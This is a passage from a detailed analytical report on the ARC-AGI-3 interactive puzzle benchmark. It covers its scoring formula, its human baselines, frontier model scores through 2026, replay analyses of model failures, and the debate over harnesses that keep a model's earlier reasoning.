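| 3 | 50 | 0.04 | 3 | 0.12 |
| 4 | Not finished | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | Not reached | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 1.62 and the weights to 15, so the game score is 1.62/15, or about 10.8%. The agent completed 60% of the levels, but mostly the ones with low weights, and it played two of them inefficiently. Even at human pace on all three, it would have scored only 6/15, or 40%. In a more typical game with seven levels, the same play would score 1.62/28, or 5.8%.

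The paper and the foundation's documentation differ on how the 1.15 cap is applied. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio of human to agent actions and then squares it. The order made no difference under the original cap of 1, but squaring 1.15 would allow a level score of about 1.32. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives 1.15 as the maximum level score. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a visual harness that used the official scorer, also applies the cap after squaring, so the official scorer almost certainly does the same, as in the formula above. An agent reaches the cap by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer does not raise the score.

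ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists two changes on 14 April, the higher cap and a new human baseline. At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of actions among the testers. Since April, it has been the median among people who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle values when an even number of people completed it.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the old baseline sometimes rewarded luck, because an early choice made without enough information could rule out the fastest solution. Also, under the old cap, a player who was slow on one level could not score 100%, however well they did on the others. Suppose a player takes 12 actions on level 4 of a five-level game, where the baseline is 10, but easily beats the baseline on every other level. They would have scored about 92% under the old cap and now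 score 100%.

### What "humans score 100%" means

For each game, the foundation recruited about ten members of the public who had never seen it and gave each person one attempt. It considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. Developers reworked games that failed this test. The foundation tested 414 candidate games with 486 people and chose the final 135 from these. "Humans score 100%" therefore means that at least two testers finished every level of each game, not that a typical person finishes every game or scores 100% under RHAE.

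Requiring two successes in ten is lenient, because a game that only one person in ten could finish would still pass about a quarter of the time. Most of the public games are easier than this minimum requires, and 16 of the 25 had at least five finishers. Completion rates vary widely, though. All ten testers finished r11l, while only two of 14 finished bp35. Across the public set, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

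People who did not finish still received partial credit. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The benchmark critic momom2 used Claude to help read the paper's graphs and arrived at a rough range of 40% to 80% (*momom2's shortform*).

The game ka59 shows why the average can be so low. Three of its ten testers finished all seven levels, one finished six, one finished five, two finished one, and three finished none. Even if they had finished those levels as efficiently as possible, their average score could not have exceeded 44%.

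The human average also depends on the test conditions. The foundation asked people to stop after about 20 minutes and cut them off after 30, which probably prevented some from finishing. But it also excluded attempts of 30 actions or fewer and people who made little effort, so the average leaves out some who gave up early. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished, which gave them a modest reason to persist with a difficult game.

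momom2 calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. That is too harsh about the selection of games. The foundation states its rule openly, and without some such rule a score of zero could simply mean that a game was impossible. But the criticism of the headline is fair. A better comparison would use the average person's RHAE, which is about 48% on the public games and probably lower on the harder private ones.

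### The first scores

The foundation tested four frontier models on the semi-private games for the launch. A later version of the paper gives different scores.

| Model | Score at launch | Score in the later version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The new scoring rules cannot fully explain the differences. They can raise but not lower the score for the same moves in the same game, yet GPT-5.4's score fell. The foundation may have run the model again or changed some of the games. It revised 15 of the 25 public games on the day it changed the rules.

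By 1 May, the foundation had also tested two newer models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The GPT-5.5 run cost about $10,000, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

These scores are too close together to rank the models. In a seven-level game, clearing the first level at human pace earns 3.6% of that game's score, which adds 0.065 percentage points to the average over 55 games. Four such levels would account for the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 also did worse than its predecessor, although it was the first Claude model to finish Pokémon Red, which suggests that the scores were unstable.

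### What went wrong in the replays

To find out why the scores were so low, the foundation examined 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game and had AI coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning. A person then checked the findings. The foundation identified three common kinds of failure but did not report how often each occurred.

In the most common failure, a model identified what an action did but not how it helped to win. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another applied the paint. It never worked out that it should rotate the container to the right position before dipping it, and it scored zero.

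Models also misidentified the new games as familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 suggested that ls20, a game about combining keys, might be Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. It then wasted moves testing that idea.

Finally, a model could clear a level without understanding why. The clearest case is ka59, which has two characters and two targets. Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly treating clicks as a way to teleport the active character. The player can switch between the characters, which Opus may have mistaken for teleporting, but the level was forgiving enough that its clicks worked anyway.

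The second level required the player to match shapes and push objects. Opus 4.7 instead turned its earlier idea into a rule that it should fill each target by clicking on it. The rule did not work, and the model never recovered. Claude had also treated guesses as facts in Pokémon, but in ka59 the problem was harder to notice because advancing to the second level had seemed to confirm the false theory.

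In the same game, GPT-5.5 correctly identified the two targets and the second character but never committed to a plan. The foundation found that in other games too, Opus 4.7 tended to settle on one theory too soon, while GPT-5.5 kept proposing new ones. In ar25, for example, GPT-5.5 detected that movements were mirrored but then compared the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

The contrast may partly come from the test setup. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the scored runs, so the foundation used separate runs that encouraged it to describe its thinking, which may have led it to list more possibilities. OpenAI later pointed out that the official harness also discarded private reasoning after every action, which makes it hard to stick to a plan.

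People had trouble with these games too. In ka59, five of the ten testers completed no more levels than Opus 4.7. But most people got further in most games. In the five public games with exactly ten attempts each, people cleared at least one level in 43 of the 50 attempts.

### Reasoning or perception?

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test reasoning rather than perception. It argues that the text format did not hold models back, because the same models could solve some games in that format with a suitable harness.

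Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, disagrees. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20, where the human baseline is about 10 actions, in several forms. With the grid as raw numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions, repeatedly ran into walls, and failed. With a picture of the same grid, it needed 12 to 24 actions. Adding a written description of the layout brought this to 12, and also letting the model write search programs brought it to six.

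In a later level of ls20, the model used up all its actions when it had only screenshots. When Banwait added an explanation of the objects and rules, it finished in six actions. Banwait concludes that the model could plan well enough once it had a correct picture of the game. But ARC-AGI-3 mainly tests whether a model can discover the rules, and the explanation supplied them, so this result is weak evidence about perception.

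The comparison between numbers and pictures is more relevant, but Banwait ran it only once, on one level of one public game. The foundation's counterexample is also inconclusive, because a harness can extract objects from the numbers before the model reasons about them. GPT-6 Astra's later score of 99.9% shows that the text format did not prevent a stronger model with better memory from doing well.

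Poor perception probably lowered the early models' scores somewhat without being their main problem. In the replays of cd82 and ar25, Opus 4.7 correctly identified what its actions did but failed when it had to turn those observations into rules and act on them.

### How far the scoring lowered the results

Squaring, level weights and the action limit all lower the score of a player who starts slowly. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Quickstart* dates the addition of squaring and level weights to 9 March, about two weeks before the launch. The foundation added squaring to penalise blind trial and error. An agent that needs ten times as many actions as a person gets 1% for a level with squaring, compared with 10% without it.

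The action limit restricts how much the squaring penalty could have lowered the scores of early 2026 models. Because full evaluations are expensive, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The ratio of human to agent actions is therefore at least one-fifth on any level the agent completes, so squaring it can reduce the level score by at most a factor of five. Without squaring, GPT-5.5 could have scored at most about 2.2% instead of 0.43%, and Opus 4.7 at most 0.9% instead of 0.18%.

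The effect of squaring varied by game. Opus 4.7 took 37 actions to clear the first level of ka59, and its score of 2.04% implies a human baseline of about 28. Without squaring, it would have scored 2.7%. On ar25, its score of 0.15% implies that it took about 4.3 times as many actions as the human baseline on the first level. Without squaring, it would have scored about 0.65%. In both games, the model lost far more from never clearing the second level than from squaring.

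Level weights matter more for a model that rarely gets past the tutorial. Completing only the first of seven levels earns at most 3.6% of the points, though it is 14% of the levels. The low weight is reasonable, since the foundation allows for tutorials that an agent can clear by luck, but it makes small scores hard to interpret. If a model clears only first levels in seven-level games, it can score 0.43% by matching human pace in about one game in eight, or by clearing the first level of every game with almost three times as many actions as a person. In the replays, GPT-5.5 scored zero on public games such as ls20, which suggests it was closer to the first case.

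The scoring thus made small scores smaller, but it did not create the gap between models and people. OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester uses the same formula, including the squaring and level weights. The human and model figures come from different sets of games, but the gap is more than a hundredfold, and the private games would have to be enormously harder for people than the other set to eliminate it.

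Squaring also matters less if models either fail to understand a game or play it well. momom2 complained that the metric is informative only near human performance. ARC Prize had expected models to waste many moves before solving a game, but it later found that frontier models generally played about as efficiently as people once they understood the rules.

That finding makes the action limit more important, because a model stopped on one level can't play the later ones, which carry most of the weight. The model loses little on the level where it is stopped, since a level that takes more than five times the baseline would earn less than 4% anyway. Suppose a model needs 60 actions for the first of five levels, where the baseline is 10, and would play the rest at human pace. It would score about 93% without the limit and zero with it.

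*ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the limit might lower scores somewhat. How much it lowered the early models' scores depends on how many would have understood a game soon after the cutoff. In ar25, Opus 4.7 discovered at step 227 that it could move the mirror's axis, which was the new element in level 2. It then invented rules about punching holes instead of using this discovery, so more moves might not have helped in that game.

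## From under 1% to near 100% on ARC-AGI-3

In spring 2026, no frontier model scored much above 0.5% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's minimal setup and 99.9% in a second setup that let it keep its private reasoning from one turn to the next. The 62.7% score better measures how much models had improved, because earlier models had played under roughly the same conditions. The 99.9% score led to an argument over whether a model's memory of its own play is part of the model or outside help.

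### Scores in the Standard harness

The foundation uses the same minimal setup, now called the Standard harness, for every provider. The model sees the game and carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Semi-private score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
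| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The December figures are less certain than the others because they rest on a single news report. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, attributes them to results the foundation released on 4 December.

A perfect score on one of the 55 games is worth 1.8 percentage points, so Opus 4.8 earned less than one game's worth of points. The foundation runs each test only once, and one run isn't enough to reliably distinguish 1.5% from 0.5%, but the later jumps are far too large for this to matter. Opus 5's score is equivalent to perfect play in about 17 games, and Astra's in about 34.

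### What changed in the test itself

The core of the setup seems to have stayed the same from March to September, but some of the conditions changed.

The prompt changed in June. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that under the original prompt, GPT and Gemini models often replied with only an action, such as "ACTION1", and so left themselves no notes for later turns. The new prompt was explicit that what models wrote would carry forward. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because it estimated that retesting would cost $40,000.

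The spring scores of the GPT and Gemini models are therefore probably too low, and some of the rise from GPT-5.5's 0.43% to Sol's 7.8% may come from the new prompt. The prompt change matters less for the Claude models, which had also written out their thinking under the old prompt. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were both tested after the change, and the score still rose from 1.5% to 30.2% in under two months.

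The spending limit also seems to have changed. Opus 4.8 exceeded the foundation's limit of $10,000 per run, and the foundation announced a strict limit for each game in response. ARC Prize still lists the $10,000 cap in its testing policy, but Astra's best run in the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 per game, compared with the $182 per game that an even split of $10,000 would allow. A strict limit would probably have stopped Astra before it finished some games, and unfinished levels earn no points. The number of points lost would depend on how the spending was distributed across the games.

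The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also raises the possibility that the foundation tested Sol through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. If so, Opus 5 may have kept more of its earlier thinking than Sol did, and the difference in APIs would explain part of the 22-point gap between the two models.

These changes make it hard to say exactly how much each model improved on the last, but they can't plausibly account for a rise from 0.5% to more than 60%.

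### From probing to rules

Replays of Opus 4.8 show an early stage of the improvement. In the game ar25, the model noticed by the fifth frame that an orange object moved three columns right whenever a blue one moved three columns left. It concluded that the two mirrored each other about column 31 and cleared the first level in 24 actions. Opus 4.7 had needed 136 actions and never stated the rule. Opus 4.7's score on this game implies a human baseline of about 32 actions, so Opus 4.8 already needed fewer actions than the typical person on that level.

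The two models also differed in dc22, a maze with toggles. Opus 4.7 used 295 actions and 17 resets without working out which object it controlled. Opus 4.8 realised at frame 30 that the toggles connected parts of the maze, and it cleared three levels. On the fourth, it used about 490 actions, switching between five theories that contradicted each other and repeating identical clicks. Opus 4.8 made no progress in tr87, where most models make some.

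Opus 5 was much more consistent. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), it finished five public games that no model had beaten before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it played four of those at or above human level. ARC Prize had little time for testing and ran the model only at high reasoning effort, so 30.2% may not have been the highest score it could reach.

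Opus 5 also translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, which the foundation had not seen a model do before. Take a mirror at column 31, as in ar25. An object in column $x$ has its reflection in column

$$x' = 62 - x$$

so an object in column 28 has its reflection in column 34. A player with this equation can calculate where both objects will end up after any sequence of moves, and can choose a sequence that puts both on their targets. A player without it has to try the moves in the game and pay for each one. Opus 4.8 had already put a similar rule into words, so the new part was writing it in a form suited to calculation.

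The foundation attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which it says let the model explore and plan with less help. That fits the replays but does not explain how the model improved. Anthropic has not explained the gain either, and training on similar puzzles could also teach a model to write such equations.

### OpenAI's experiment with two settings

Five days after Opus 5's result, OpenAI published an experiment on its own model, Sol. Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in graph theory, and had finished Pokémon FireRed, so the researchers wondered why it scored only 7.8% on small puzzle games. They saw in its attempts that it thought for a long time before each action and still made little progress. They traced much of the problem to two features of the official harness.

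The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. OpenAI explains that this left Sol without the plans behind its past moves. For example, if Sol had planned six moves and made the first, a step to the left, on the next turn it would see that it had moved left, perhaps with a short remark, but would have to work out the other five moves again.

The harness also used rolling truncation. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the oldest messages disappeared. That sounds like a lot of text, but each frame of the game is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, or 4,096 characters at one character per cell. The window could therefore hold at most

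$$\frac{175{,}000}{4{,}096} \approx 42$$

frames. In ka59, where the human baseline for the first level alone is about 28 actions, even a model playing at human pace would start to lose its first observations early in the game. To keep a fact for longer, the model had to repeat it in newer notes before the old ones disappeared.

This may also explain some of Opus 4.8's confusion in dc22. If the harness treated it the same way, its 490 actions on the fourth level produced enough frames to fill the window more than ten times. The model could easily have returned to a theory after losing the evidence against it.

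OpenAI's researchers then rebuilt the harness using the company's Responses API. Each request included the previous response's identifier, which gave the model access to its earlier reasoning again. The researchers report that Sol then needed less thought per move, since it could build on that reasoning, and that it followed more coherent strategies.

Next, they replaced rolling truncation with compaction, so the system summarised the history when it approached the limit. They also changed the limit from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens. The two limits are nearly equal in practice, because most of the text consists of grids, and OpenAI's models process each character of a grid as one token.

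With both settings, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about one-sixth as many output tokens. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI did not report a score for each setting alone, so the experiment does not show which one mattered more. It also does not show how much the result would vary from run to run. But a rise of 25 points with no change to the model is strong evidence that the official harness had prevented Sol from using abilities it already had. Memory was clearly not Sol's only problem, since even with both settings it scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester on the same games.

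### Why 38.3% does not beat 30.2%

Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% from the semi-private ones, so the scores can't be compared directly. The Decoder nevertheless reported that Sol had overtaken Opus 5.

Models of that period scored much lower on the semi-private games than on the public ones. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, while Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% and 1.5%. If Sol's result with the two settings had fallen in the same proportions, it would have been between 12% and 22% on the semi-private games, which is below Opus 5. These ratios are a crude guide, since the gap could easily narrow as scores rise, but they show that the claimed lead might not exist.

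The foundation has made conflicting statements about the public games. When it announced Opus 4.8's scores, it described them as easier by design than the semi-private ones, as *ARC-AGI-3* does. In its current testing policy, it describes the public games as harder and expects models to score higher on the semi-private set. Both pairs of scores above fit the earlier description.

### Astra in both harnesses

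In September, the foundation tested Astra in the Standard harness and in a new one, the Provider Adapter, which uses a provider's own retained reasoning and compaction. Both tests used the semi-private games. The foundation ran each at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. ARC Prize published these scores and costs:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
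| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the Provider Adapter, effort barely affects the score. The best and worst scores are 3.2 points apart, less than the value of two games. The best run used high effort rather than maximum, but one run at each level is too few to conclude that high effort is better. In the Standard harness, by contrast, scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%.

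A likely reason is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct its understanding of the game on every turn, and more effort makes each reconstruction better. A model that still has its earlier conclusions can use them instead.

Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because, with private reasoning switched off, it did its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness kept, whereas at low effort it did some of that thinking in private and lost it. Comparing the length and content of the notes at the two levels would be a simple way to check.

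With the Provider Adapter, the model scored 96.7% even at no reasoning effort. If that setting turns off private reasoning, the adapter had little of it to preserve, so most of the 61-point gain over the Standard harness must have come from better handling of the visible history. That would suggest that compaction mattered more than OpenAI's account of Sol implies. But the foundation tested compaction and the preservation of reasoning only together, and the model may still do some hidden processing at that setting.

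With the Provider Adapter, runs also became cheaper with each increase in thinking effort, from none to maximum. Each move requires another request in which the model processes its history again, so a model that understands a game sooner and makes fewer moves can save more than the extra thinking costs.

Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level with both harnesses. ARC Prize reports that on these, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and its runs were about 3.66 times as fast. The 80 games in the two sets and six effort levels make 480 combinations, so the token comparison covers only about a third of them, mostly those where the Standard harness worked reasonably well.

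Much of the press coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet made this mistake itself. The proper comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase in about two months, though Astra may have had a larger budget. Sol has no published semi-private score with the Provider Adapter, so the equivalent comparison can't be made for models with memory.

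### Later models

Google's Gemini 4 Argon also showed a gap between the harnesses, as OpenAI's models did. According to Faisal, it scored 97.5% with the Provider Adapter and 49.8% without it.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
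| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |

The last row assumes that Fable 5.2's best score, 97.72%, came from the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the score without naming the harness, but it is so far above the reported Standard score that the assumption is almost certainly correct.

The order of the models depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness and trails it slightly with the Provider Adapter. The second difference is too small to mean much, because all four models score near the maximum with the adapter. The Standard harness still separates them, but the differences partly reflect how well each model writes useful notes for itself.

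Not every new model does well. The foundation's list, which runs to 20 November, includes Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines at 2.6%, and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.4%. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.1% in September, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35.0%. The list doesn't show which harness each model used, so some of them might do much better with their earlier reasoning available.

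Inkling 2 Small had scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, where the model sees examples of a rule and has to apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 also requires the model to decide what to try, work out the goal and keep track of what it has learned. Doing well on ARC-AGI-2 was not enough to do well on ARC-AGI-3, at least for smaller models in late 2026.

### What Astra wrote down

Astra's notes help explain how it did fairly well even in the Standard harness. ARC Prize found that Astra described each game in its own compact shorthand, somewhat like algebra or computer code.

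In s5i5, the player clicks on controls to rotate coloured mechanisms and change their length. Astra referred to the colours by number and wrote its plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". On another line it listed where to click for each operation, with "rotate=(49,18)" giving the coordinates of the rotation control. On a third it recorded the level, the current rotation and the length of the mechanisms. In wa30, where the player moves a character that can carry things, Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where "P" was the character's position and "empty" meant it was carrying nothing.

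Together, notes like these contain the current state of the game, the remaining plan and how to carry it out. A model that reads them on its next turn can continue without seeing the reasoning that produced them. The s5i5 plan dates from frame 219 and the wa30 note from frame 708. A window of about 42 frames would have lost the start of the game long before either point.

Shorthand alone would not prevent false notes like those that delayed Claude in Pokémon, since a wrong rule is as easy to write in symbols as in words. But a precise rule makes a precise prediction that the next frame can disprove. A line giving the exact length a mechanism should have after a click is much easier to disprove than "The switch probably does something in the east."

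ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, though they were less precise and dense. It describes Astra as building compact symbolic models of the games, which is a fair description of the notes.

The foundation also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a more elaborate harness that let it execute code, and the model turned its rules into programs. In the maze game tu93, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then others for fighting guards, predicting the movements of patrols, and comparing its predictions with what happened. These results reflect the model and its tools together, and the human testers had no comparable tools.

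### Fewer moves than people, at a higher price

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and on average it needed 51.7% fewer actions per level. The baseline leaves out people who got stuck on a level, which makes the result more impressive. The result is also hard to explain by trial and error, because a player trying moves blindly cannot consistently finish in half the usual number of actions.

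Counting moves favours the model in one respect, because Astra could think at great length before each move without adding to its count. The human testers had about 20 minutes per game, and trying a key is often the quickest way for a person to find out what it does. A person who had unlimited time and knew that only moves counted would probably use fewer. Astra also received the grid as exact text, which makes it easier to calculate positions. The result shows that Astra learned from less interaction with the games, but it doesn't show that learning took Astra less effort.

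People were much cheaper than Astra. Testers earned a basic rate of $115 per session and attempted about nine games in that time, so each attempt cost about $12.78, or $17.78 with the $5 bonus for finishing. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, roughly 19 to 27 times as much as one human attempt.

Astra finished almost every game, however, while people finished only 42% of their attempts on the public set. At that rate, a completed game would cost about $35 in human pay, and Astra would cost about ten times as much. The human cost is probably somewhat higher on the semi-private games if these are harder for people.

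ARC Prize also offers a comparison based on energy. A brain running at 20 watts for 90 minutes uses about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity, or less than a tenth of a cent per game. Astra costs about half a million times as much. This comparison is unfair to the model, because an API price covers chips, buildings, staff and profit as well as electricity. Human pay is a better match for an API price, although it mostly compensates people for their time.

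According to TNW, OpenAI cited the 99.9% score when it presented Astra as the start of an era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). But ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", and the foundation points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most problems outside a benchmark. It still calls the result a step change in what frontier models can do.

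### Does memory belong to the model?

At the launch, the foundation tested models without custom software because, as The Decoder summarises its reasoning, a truly general system should not need outside help with a new task. OpenAI did not dispute that aim, but disagreed with the foundation about whether a model's own earlier reasoning counts as outside help.

OpenAI argues that a harness that deletes a model's private thinking is not neutral, because it tests the model under conditions that it wasn't trained for and that users rarely encounter. The company trains its models to think in private messages that stay in the conversation, and it keeps those messages in ChatGPT and in its coding agent Codex. OpenAI benefits from the higher scores, but the foundation's own tests of Astra found an even larger effect, so the argument doesn't depend on trusting the company.

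François Chollet made a similar distinction. He ruled out harnesses that were made specifically for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general API settings if they were available to every customer and the provider had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs clearly.

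By that standard, the Provider Adapter is legitimate. It contains no maps, search programs or hints about the games, and it gives the model back only the model's own work. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) rightly led with the lower score, but "custom" is misleading because the features are specific to OpenAI, not to the benchmark. TNW also goes too far in claiming that the 99.9% score came from the harness and not the model. The harness could not have raised a model that never understood the games to that score, and TNW itself notes that any developer can use these features.

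ARC Prize still has a reasonable case for keeping the Standard harness. The harness contains all the information a player needs, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. The harness also gives every model the same interface, which makes it easier to compare models from different companies.

But the same interface can affect models very differently. In June's prompt problem, one wording worked well enough for Claude, which wrote out its thinking, but badly for GPT and Gemini, which kept theirs private. A harness that deletes private reasoning will always penalise a model that does most of its thinking there. This might be why Fable 5.2 loses only about 16 points in the Standard harness while Argon loses almost 48, although Fable 5.2 may just write better notes.

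The Provider Adapter is the fairer choice for comparing AI systems with people. The foundation's testing policy aims to give both the same procedure, and the human testers could remember what they were thinking one move earlier. A person who forgot every plan after each key press and had only brief notes would probably have done badly too.

However, the Provider Adapter makes the models harder to study. The foundation can replay Astra's actions but can't see everything it carried forward from earlier turns, because the preserved reasoning is hidden. In the Standard harness, researchers can use the visible notes to check whether a model understood a game or merely got through a level, as they did with Opus 4.7 in ka59.

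ARC Prize decided in September to publish both scores. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now defines the two harnesses, and its testing policy commits it to labeling every result. But the summary list of results still gives one unlabeled figure per model, so a reader who sees 100% for GPT-6.2 would not know that the model reportedly scores 70.3% when it has only its notes.

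## Systems built for ARC-AGI-3

In summer 2026, several teams reported scores near 100% on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, using models that had scored far lower in the foundation's official tests. They built harnesses that let a model write code, search a complete record of its play and test plans before making a move. The teams did not retrain the models. Their scores on the public games are weak evidence of general ability, because anyone can study those games in advance. The foundation's 2026 competition used hidden games, and its winner scored 72.56%.

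### Schema: writing the rules as a program

Schema is a harness from the company Impossible Research and two American universities. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, compare its method to the way a physicist works. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a function $f$ that takes the current grid $g_t$ and an action $a_t$ and predicts the next grid. The function fits the record of play if

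$$f(g_t, a_t) = g_{t+1}$$

for every move $t$ so far. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, explain that Schema gives the model a tool for running this check. The model then uses breadth-first search to find a plan inside its own program.

In Tidewell, the invented puzzle about bells and water, suppose the model has written a program in which the red bell raises the water two floors and the blue bell lowers it one. The program predicts the first eight moves correctly. On the ninth, the water starts one floor below the top, and the red bell raises it only one floor. The model adds a rule that the water stops at the top, then checks the new version against all nine moves. Once the program fits, the model can use it to try sequences of bells until one brings the boat to the exit, and only then play that sequence in the real game.

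This raises the score because RHAE counts moves made in the game but not in a simulation. Suppose a level has a human baseline of 20 actions, the model needs eight to learn the rules, and the shortest solution takes ten. With four keys there are about a million ten-move sequences, which a program can search quickly. If the model finds the solution this way, it uses 18 actions and gets full marks. If it first tries three wrong ten-move plans in the real game, it uses 48 and scores 17%.

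A program can pass the check by matching every recorded move but still be wrong about a situation the model has never tried, so the model has to choose informative experiments.

### The rule for rerunning weak games

Zeng and colleagues report scores of 98.98% on the public games with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Claude version, Opus 4.8 played every game first. The stronger Fable 5 then replayed any game on which Opus scored below 80, and the team kept the higher score. In the OpenAI version, Sol played first at extra-high reasoning effort, then used maximum effort to replay the games on which it had scored poorly.

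The team fixed this rule in advance and disclosed it, which is much better than picking the best runs afterwards. But the rule would raise the score even if the second model were no stronger than the first. Suppose a model scores 60 or 100 on a game with equal probability, for an average of 80. If it gets a second try whenever it scores 60, and the better score counts, the average rises to 90.

A person playing a new game could not follow the rule either, because they would need the score to decide which games to repeat, and calculating the score requires the human baseline. The foundation's human testers got one attempt at each game.

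### A log and a shell

PRO-LONG, which Fox and colleagues built at Duke University, is much simpler. It appends every observation, action and result to a log file, so nothing is lost through truncation or summarising. The model searches the file with ordinary coding tools. In the game s5i5, for example, Fable 5 wrote a script to replay its logged actions through its own simulator, compared the predicted boards with the real ones, and corrected a rule.

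With Fable 5 and a generous action limit, PRO-LONG scored 97.4% on the public games, counting the better of two runs. Fox and colleagues also rescored the published runs of specialised harnesses and compared them with PRO-LONG under a limit of 500 actions per game. PRO-LONG scored three points higher with Opus 4.6 and two to four points lower with GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Its prompt is about 30 lines long, compared with about 600 for one of the other harnesses, Sergey Rodionov's baseline1.

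Baseline1 had the model write a simulator, simplify it at intervals and check it against an exact log of play. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, acknowledges that combining these steps made it unclear which one accounted for the agent's performance. Fox and colleagues tested the log separately by running the same coding agent with and without it, and found that it added 18 points on average.

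Opus 4.6 averaged 42.4% with PRO-LONG. The log added between 15.7 and 21 points for each model tested, so Opus 4.6 must have scored between 21% and 27% without it. The model had scored 0.5% on the semi-private games in the foundation's setup, which provides no tools. Those games are harder, but the difference between the two scores without the log is large enough to suggest that ordinary coding tools helped about as much as the log.

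The log also helped in NetHack, where an agent with it scored up to 2.2 times as high as the same agent without it. PRO-LONG therefore seems more like a general memory aid than a set of tricks for grid puzzles.

### The same loop with weak and strong models

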